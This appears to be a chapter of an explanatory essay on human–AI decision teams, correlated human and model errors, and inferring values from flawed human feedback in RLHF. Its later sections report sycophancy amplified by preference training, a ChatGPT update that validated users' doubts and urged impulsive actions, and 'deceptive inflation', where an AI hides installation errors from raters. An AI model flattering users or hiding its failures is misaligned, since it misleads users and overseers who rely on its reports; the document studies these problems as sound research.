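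Real methods for choosing between the answers captured almost none of the 12.7 points. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Some rules chose the more confident answer, some used the person's answer when the model's confidence was low, and others used past cases to estimate which source was more likely to be right. Even picking the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results gave an average 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone.

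Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. If one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are drawn at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for agreement among the human raters was only 64%, and guessing would give 50%.

The 78% is also higher than any real method could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins are each right half the time. A perfect selector would be right 75% of the time, but no real method could beat 50%.

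Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, stress that researchers can measure complementarity only on cases with known answers. A doctor can't tell from a good record whom to believe about the next patient. Two poor judges can also achieve complementarity if they are slightly more accurate together than either is alone, and the usual measure doesn't include the time they spend.

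### Learning whom to trust in chess

In chess, people have chosen well between human and machine judgement. In eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, players could team up with chess programs. These teams, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, even though the programs were already superhuman.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams by pairing the 1900-level Maia, which imitates people, with a version of Leela of similar strength. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

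| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 48–50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 54% |
| Team with a near-perfect selector | 80% |

At its strongest setting, the engine would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself, but it was a worse manager than the trained network, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would also play the rest of the game. The network was given only the position, not the suggested moves, and learned from results which teammate tended to do better in which positions.

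The near-perfect selector simulated the rest of the game against the actual opponent, so part of its 80% comes from foresight that no real manager could have. When Shoresh and Loewenstein used a somewhat stronger Leela, both the engine and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone. With larger gaps in strength, neither did, although the near-perfect selector still produced large gains. By then, Maia helped only on a few important moves, which were hard to identify.

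No people took part in these games, and the researchers trained each manager for one pair and one opponent, using many game results. Hospitals rarely have that much feedback about one doctor and one model.

### How assistance changes people's mistakes

Designers can also show people an AI's suggestions before they answer. Shi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with other groups of raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

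The table compares people's accuracy with and without help. The figures in the third and last columns follow from the reported results.

| Condition | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78% |
| Choosing among Sonnet's answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 77% |
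| Sharing the task with Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71% |

With a model's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their errors became more like the model's. They did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong, which is where their own judgement was most useful. On dangerous robot plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

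Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On a dataset about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so something else must have made its wrong answers persuasive. Gemini often left people little to do, and on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

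Shi and colleagues don't treat these differences as proven effects of assistance, because they recruited the groups separately and have no record of random assignment. On two datasets, the assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could. Still, people's accuracy on the AI's errors fell by about 15 points with both methods, so assistance is the most likely cause.

Such comparisons can mislead when the groups differ in size. In early data for one dataset, each question had about seven unaided answers but three assisted ones. The larger groups voted more accurately because they averaged out more individual errors, and this difference in size reversed the apparent effect of assistance.

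### Results from hundreds of experiments

In most other experiments too, AI helps people, but the team does not outperform its better member. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

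The result depended strongly on who was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows both patterns:

| Task | People | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

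In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own answer. People who can barely spot a fake review, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's later review, described in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and includes almost none of the studies in their earlier one. Human–AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone). Teams did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers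 checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Those errors are unlikely to explain the main result, because it closely matches that of the earlier review.

The more accurate an AI model is, the less a person can improve on its answers. If a model is right 99% of the time, a person can correct it in at most 1% of cases and must avoid overruling it in the other 99%.

### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

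People can also give too much weight to an AI that agrees with them. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. An AI then flags the same shadow. If the doctor treats this as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16:9, or 64%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

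Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when it makes an AI's advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each average many small clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate the AI is but wrongly assumes that its errors are independent of their own. The expected squared error is then

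1/T + 2 × λ × τ_AI / T²

where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_AI. Each τ is a precision, the reciprocal of a variance: τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's information and τ_AI for the AI's. The first part of the formula is the error if the two sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap.

With τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and an overlap of 60%, the errors are:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Best possible combination |
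|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI slightly harms the person's performance because it mostly repeats what the person knows. The middle AI helps, and the team does better than either member alone. With the strongest AI, the person would do better to accept its answer unchanged. The AI's advice always helps the person when the overlap, λ, is below one half. When λ is above one half, the advice helps only if τ_AI exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1). With enough overlap, no AI, however strong, produces a team better than both members.

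This is a theoretical result that assumes people never learn to allow for the overlap. Earlier experiments have found that people neglect correlation, but Amin, Bennouna and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work. When a radiologist and the model share a blind spot and both miss a nodule, the radiologist treats the model's failure to flag it as an independent second opinion and becomes too confident that the X-ray is clear.

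### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Sometimes the person doesn't know how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a forecaster can still be sure of gaining from it. Let δ be the smallest covariance with the truth that she can expect of the AI's forecasts, γ the largest covariance its errors might have with hers, and *v* the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. In their basic model, some weight on the AI's forecast is certain to help only if

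γ < δ × *v*

If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is at most zero and the condition holds for any AI known to be informative. If they go in the same direction, the AI has to be more informative or the forecaster less accurate for the condition to hold. With δ = 0.5, it holds for γ up to 0.3 when error makes up 60% of the forecaster's variation, and up to 0.1 when error makes up 20%.

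Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, but 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

The 0.96 correlation between their errors may overstate how similarly people and models reasoned. Suppose two forecasters who have never met give every event a 50% chance. Both are 50 points too low whenever an event happens and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly. Some of the correlation may come from events that neither people nor models could have foreseen.

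The researchers also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors less human-like, such as asking them to correct likely human mistakes or consider what others might have missed. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments changed it from 0.22 to −0.34. Combining the model's forecasts with people's then reduced the squared error by about 6%, even though the contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the model's usual ones.

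### Another model as the second judge

A second AI model is cheaper than a second person, but its mistakes may be more similar to the first model's than a person's would be. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and a human committee. A selector that always chose the correct answer when at least one of the pair gave it would have been right on 74.9% of the items with the two models, and on 78% to 79% with either model and the human committee.

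Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity between models. It resembles error consistency, but also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to every option. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend.

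This matters when developers use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

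They also found that in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, the strong model gained more on tasks where it differed more from the weaker one. This is consistent with the misfit inequality.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The vote did worse than the best model partly because the models shared errors and partly because it counted the weakest models' answers as much as the best model's.

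### Why partners need to anticipate people

An AI's likeness to people has mostly been a disadvantage in the tasks discussed so far, which all involve judging separate cases. But when a person and an AI act together, each has to predict what the other will do.

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied human–AI teamwork with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a behavioural clone, a model trained to imitate human players. For example, an agent and its copy might both learn to circle the kitchen clockwise, and the agent would then get stuck when a person came the other way. Agents that had trained with a clone did better with human-like partners and, by a smaller margin, with real people.

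Karim Hamade and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with two team versions of chess. In one, a coin toss decides which teammate makes each move. In the other, one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. The researchers built strong agents to play alongside weaker programs that imitate people. These agents were weaker at ordinary chess than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, but teams with the agents beat teams with the engine, since a brilliant move is less useful if the partner won't know how to follow it up.

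In both results, the agent had to expect human mistakes, as the Diplomacy agents did, but it didn't have to repeat them. Human data may not be necessary. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained *Overcooked* agents with a varied group of artificial partners, including less skilled, half-trained ones. With real people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a model that imitated human players. Training with varied partners seems to have helped more than training with an imitation of people.

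People also need to anticipate what the AI will do, especially when it will fail. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating a model to a more accurate version can make a human–AI team perform worse. They defined an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays, and a radiologist has learned to recognise the kinds of image it gets wrong. She reads those 20 herself, gets 15 right, and accepts the model's answers on the rest, so the team scores 95. An updated model is right on 90 images but makes eight new mistakes among the 80 she doesn't check. If she keeps her old habits, the team's score falls to 87. The update is still right on 72 of the 80 images the old model got right, which gives it a compatibility of 90%. Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising new errors during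 training, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

In other experiments that year, Bansal and colleagues had people decide when to accept an AI's recommendations about objects on a simulated production line. How well people learned when to distrust the AI depended on how simple and consistent its pattern of failure was. An AI's errors can therefore be predictable without resembling human errors. For example, an X-ray model that always struggles with images from one old scanner is easy to supervise, even though no radiologist has that weakness.

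### Keeping the cooperation without the shared errors

A designer can therefore separate much of what makes an AI a good partner from what makes it a poor second judge. The model can use radiologists' terms, mark findings where they expect to see them and make errors they can learn to anticipate, while it learns to diagnose from biopsy results. This is harder when people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them.

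In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model a person who decides whether to follow an AI's advice. When confident, the person always keeps their own answer. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases on which it agreed with them. An AI that corrects people when they are confident therefore has less influence when they are unsure. The researchers prove that a single model generally can't be best at both winning trust and correcting errors, so they train two models and switch between them. One imitates the person on cases where they are likely to be confident, and the other aims to be right on the rest.

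Suppose a doctor is confident on 60 of 100 cases and right on 54 of those 60. Working alone, she would be right on 60% of the other 40.

| AI design | Agreement on her confident cases | AI's accuracy on her unsure cases | Team's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate overall | 80% | 75% | 82.8 |
| Specialised in her unsure cases | 60% | 85% | 84 |
| Switches between two models | 100% | 85% | 88 |

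In tests based on data about how accurately and confidently people classify images, switching raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model and 6% over a single model trained for team performance. But these tests relied on the researchers' model of how people use advice.

The doctor's six confident mistakes remain in every row, and the switching design agrees with all six. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule behind the collarbone will often be confident that the image is clear. The AI would then gain her trust by agreeing with the mistakes she needs a second judge to catch. This does no harm in the researchers' model, since she would ignore a correction anyway. A real doctor might listen to a good correction, or become even more certain of a mistake when the AI agrees.

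Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, set separate limits on the two ways an AI can fail its user. The person lists the answers they consider possible, and the AI returns its own list. If the person's list contains the truth, the AI may leave it out only rarely. If the person has missed the truth, the AI must usually add it. In the simplest version, the AI includes an answer *y* when

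score(*y*) ≤ *b* if *y* is on the person's list, and score(*y*) ≤ *a* if it isn't

where a lower score means that the answer fits the case better. The AI can thus be cautious about discarding a doctor's diagnosis and still add one that never occurred to her. For conversations with several rounds, the method adjusts its limits as true answers come in. Noorani and colleagues tested it in simulated medical conversations and with people solving picture puzzles. It kept both kinds of failure near the chosen rates, and changing those rates shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways. It can do this only if somebody later finds out the right answer, and an AI can meet strict limits by returning a list too long to be useful.

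Other designs protect the person's own judgement. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. They also cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

A hospital could combine these ideas by having the radiologist record her reading before a model trained on biopsies marks suspicious areas, and using a CT scan to settle important disagreements. She would still have to take the model's marks seriously where she sees nothing, and the extra scans would cost money and expose some healthy patients to radiation. The hospital could also track how many nodules she finds in her first reading that the model misses. If that number fell with the same model and similar patients, she might be starting to share the model's blind spots.

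## Inferring what people want from judgements that contain mistakes

Developers training an AI assistant to give advice or explanations usually have no independent test result, such as a biopsy, to train it on. Instead, they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They want the assistant to give people what they value, but they can learn this only from human judgements, which contain individual and shared errors like other human labels.

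### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* that is meant to represent its value. They usually assume that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

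Rearranging this gives the lead that best fits the share *p* of raters who prefer A:

r_A − r_B = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose answer A explains a medicine clearly but gives the wrong maximum dose, while answer B is clumsier but correct. The raters can't tell that the dose is wrong, and 70% of them prefer A. The reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. With 100 raters, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0.42 to 1.28. With 10,000 raters, it narrows to between 0.80 and 0.89. The extra raters make the estimate more precise, but it still favours the answer with the wrong dose. The formula allows for random mistakes by raters, but it assumes that raters prefer the better answer more often than not.

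Developers then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The best solution has the same exponential form as the one that anchored game-playing programs to human moves, with the original assistant as the anchor. Suppose the assistant originally gave the wrong dose 20% of the time:

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Wrong dose after training |
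|---|---|
| Very large | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 95% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant makes the mistake more consistently than the raters favoured it.

### Which rater errors get through

The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

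Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference makes an assistant more sycophantic. For questions in which the user reveals a false belief, they compared answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user. When the penalty keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If the logistic model fits the raters' choices, this happens exactly when the average of ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers is positive, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The result already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

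Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction on average.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Preference training therefore doesn't always make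 sycophancy worse, although the one fully trained assistant they tested was more sycophantic than its version before that training.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, assistants trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions should be more sycophantic than those trained on independent raters' judgements.

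Sycophancy has also appeared in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on 25 April 2025 made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Reward models also favour confident wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. When correct answers expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), describes similar findings and concludes that RLHF amplifies overconfident wording. But it also cites a finding that the percentages models give for their own confidence became better calibrated after RLHF.

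Reward models can also give too much weight to length, which is a reasonable clue to quality because longer answers are often more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length among these models' known biases, along with bullet points, jargon and vague statements that touch on many things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters also rely on length when they are tired or can't judge the content.

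*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that fatigue could push raters' judgements in the same direction, because raters often work under the same conditions. Averaging their judgements would not remove this shared error, and checking whether they agree would not reveal it. This is a hypothesis, and the paper proposes an audit to test it.

More generally, training on people's approval can raise approval without making answers more correct.

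### Modelling mistakes in order to subtract them

One remedy is to give less weight to doubtful judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) weights each comparison by an estimate of how rational the rater is likely to be on it. This should help when there are sounder comparisons on the same question. But if raters choose the wrong dose in every comparison, reducing the weights can't make the reward model score the right one higher, because that would require a model of the mistake itself.

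In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) build such a model for temptation and false beliefs. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A program could predict each cigarette the person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

Their model of temptation uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of value *V* after a delay *d* feels as if it were worth

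*V* / (1 + *k* × *d*)

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. With the doughnut shop four minutes away and the café six, the doughnut feels worth 1.2 and the meal 1.4, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two minutes away, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the meal 3.3. The person goes in.

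Evans and colleagues' program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience, and works out how well each explains a person's choices. In one test, a simulated person ate at the doughnut shop two times out of three. The routes suggested temptation, so the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is only a little better than even, which seems fair for three observations. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

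The program needs an accurate model of human weakness, but a system that uses its conclusions can still guide the person to the café. Diplomacy agents similarly predicted other players' habits without adopting them.

If we know a person's bias, we can sometimes learn more about what they want from their choices than we could if they were perfectly rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so its path doesn't show which reward it prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

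But modelling the wrong bias can be worse than modelling none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because it takes longer than expected. A system that attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

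Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around small maps, and made some of these people choose partly at random as well. They trained a neural network to imitate how each person planned, then used it to infer the person's goals. To test the inferred goals, they measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing them.

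| How the system interpreted behaviour | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumed good choices with random noise | 80% |
| Learned the biases, with the true goals known for some tasks | 90% |
| Learned the biases, starting from near-perfect choices | 86% |
| Learned the biases with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but the network was only an approximate planner. When the simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planner that assumed perfect choices achieved 98%, compared with about 87% for the networks that learned biases. When the person's choices were noisy, that exact planner achieved only 9%. The experiments used only simulated people, and real people's biases might also differ from task to task.

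### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

A theoretical result explains the last row of the table. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even knowing exactly what someone would do in every situation isn't enough to determine what they value.

They describe a person with three objects. The policy π states what the person does in each situation. The reward function *R* states how much they value each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill and biases. An explanation of the person is a pair (*p*, *R*) that produces the observed policy:

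*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees a person's behaviour, π, and has to infer both the reward function *R* and the planner *p* that turns *R* into π. Any reward function can fit, because some planner ignores *R* and always produces π.

Suppose a radiologist reports ordinary nodules but calls every image with a nodule behind the collarbone clear. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
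|---|---|---|
| Rational | Exactly the readings she gives, including the misses | Picks what she values most |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of the readings she gives | Picks what she values least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| Ordinary human judgement | Finding every nodule | Chooses well, but overlooks one area |

All four predict the same reading of every image, so watching her read more images can't help.

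Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help either. They measure complexity, *K*, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation that fits can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so

K(π) ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + a small constant

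Each of the first three explanations is also easy to build from the policy. For the rational one, a program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. For the anti-rational one, it reverses the sign of the rewards and picks the lowest. For the indifferent one, it sets all rewards to zero and follows the policy. Therefore

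K(each of the three) ≤ K(π) + another small constant

Together, the inequalities mean that no explanation can be much simpler than these three. The ordinary explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

Even if it were false, simplicity couldn't distinguish the ordinary explanation from its mirror image. Define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then applies *p*. It follows that

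(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The mirror-image explanation has the opposite values and fits just as well, with two extra minus signs. Whether this difference is a "small constant" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation is very short, but they would already have to know which explanation was right.

The same ambiguity affects the medicine example. The 70% vote for A can be explained equally well by A being ahead by 0.85 and raters tending to pick the better answer, or by B being ahead by 0.85 and raters tending to pick the worse one.

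### What can be added to behaviour

People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others probably value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The logistic formula makes one such assumption, that raters tend to choose the better answer. Shah and colleagues' systems needed either near-perfect choices to start from or some tasks with known goals.

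Evans and colleagues checked their assumptions against people's by showing 120 people some of the simulated routes and asking how plausible various explanations were. People rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, and the program had inferred these too. This supports the program as a model of how people interpret one another, but it doesn't show that those interpretations are correct.

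Researchers can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. The answers help, but they aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say they value. Another limitation is that people can't report mistakes they don't know about, such as something a radiologist overlooked on a scan.

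Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help tell apart explanations of it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is stronger, and she stays in. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. If Alice were a program, an observer could use her code to tell which calculation she made, but would have to know what each part of the code represents. This is harder to work out for a brain.

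### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can also choose sensibly but be wrong about what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for raters who see only part of the AI's work. They kept the logistic formula but replaced the true value of each outcome with the value the rater expects, given what they saw.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and the rater sees only a log. The AI can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that the AI never tried or that it failed and hid the error. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that half of all attempts succeed.

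| What the AI does | True average value | Apparent value if the rater suspects 10% of empty logs | Apparent value if the rater suspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

If the rater is trusting, training favours hiding errors. The installation works half the time, and when it fails, the rater sees an empty log and judges it to be worth only −0.6.

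Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the AI's behaviour looks better to raters and makes them overestimate its results more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the AI sacrifices real value to keep raters from underestimating its results. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if what happens fully determines what raters see, any policy that is best by the ratings but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

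If developers know what raters believe, they can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simple cases with simulated raters. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the raters' beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the right values. Suppose two outcomes look identical and the rater considers them equally likely. Developers can then learn only the outcomes' average value from the ratings. If the average is 6, both could be worth 6, or one could be worth 16 and the other −4.

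*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a later theoretical paper, describes raters' beliefs more realistically. People rarely imagine every possible sequence of events, so the theory represents their beliefs as a list of features, such as "the robot is holding the ball". In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and raters watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. Ordinary training rewards the hovering, but if developers know what the raters believed, they can credit the approval to grasping instead.

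Lang and Forré show that this can recover the rater's values completely if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate all the features that matter. Developers wouldn't need an exact list of those features. They could use a broader model if it can represent every set of values and ratings possible under the true model, and if the observations vary enough to separate its extra features too. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the theory assumes that developers already know how beliefs and values produce ratings.

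### Asking for judgements after the result

Developers can try to correct a rater's false beliefs before asking for a judgement, instead of modelling those beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. In ordinary training, the rater judges the assistant at the end of the conversation, when a false claim about a television can still make the advice seem helpful. In their version, the rater first sees a simulated result of the purchase, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper required. In the main experiments, the same language model played the shopper and simulated the result.

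They then tested both assistants with 200 people. "True utility" is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
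| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants scored almost the same on immediate satisfaction, but the second was much more useful. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated results needn't be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant can't influence them through what it tells the shopper and so gains nothing by creating false hopes.

But the simulation has to reveal the mistake. This is easy when the mistake is overlooking a television's missing feature, because the product's specifications would show it. A nodule that nobody noticed is harder, because a simulator trained on hospital records in which scans with missed nodules are labelled clear would often show the rater a healthy patient.

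## When to copy the human process and when to aim for outcomes people endorse

Whether a model should copy people's judgements depends largely on whether a hidden fact could show those judgements to be wrong. A shopper who praises a television will take back the praise on learning that it lacks the resolution they asked for. No such fact could overturn the judgement that two photographs look the same if nobody can see any difference between them, even if a light meter measures one.

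### Evidence about the answer, or part of the answer

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the right answer would change if everyone responded differently. If every radiologist called an X-ray clear, a tumour in the patient would still be there. Their readings are only evidence about the tumour, and a developer who can get better evidence, such as a biopsy, should prefer it. But if everyone lost the ability to distinguish two shades of green, the shades would look the same. The human response is the standard in this case because it is part of what makes the answer right. Philosophers call such qualities response-dependent.

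Image compression is mostly judged by how the result looks to people. The JPEG format saves space partly by discarding fine colour detail that human eyes barely register. A program that only minimised the numerical difference between pixels would waste storage on detail nobody sees, so the developer should copy the limits of human vision. But if a diagnostic model will also analyse the image, looking the same to people is only evidence that the useful information survived. A hospital X-ray compressed until radiologists can't tell it from the original may have lost faint texture that the model could use.

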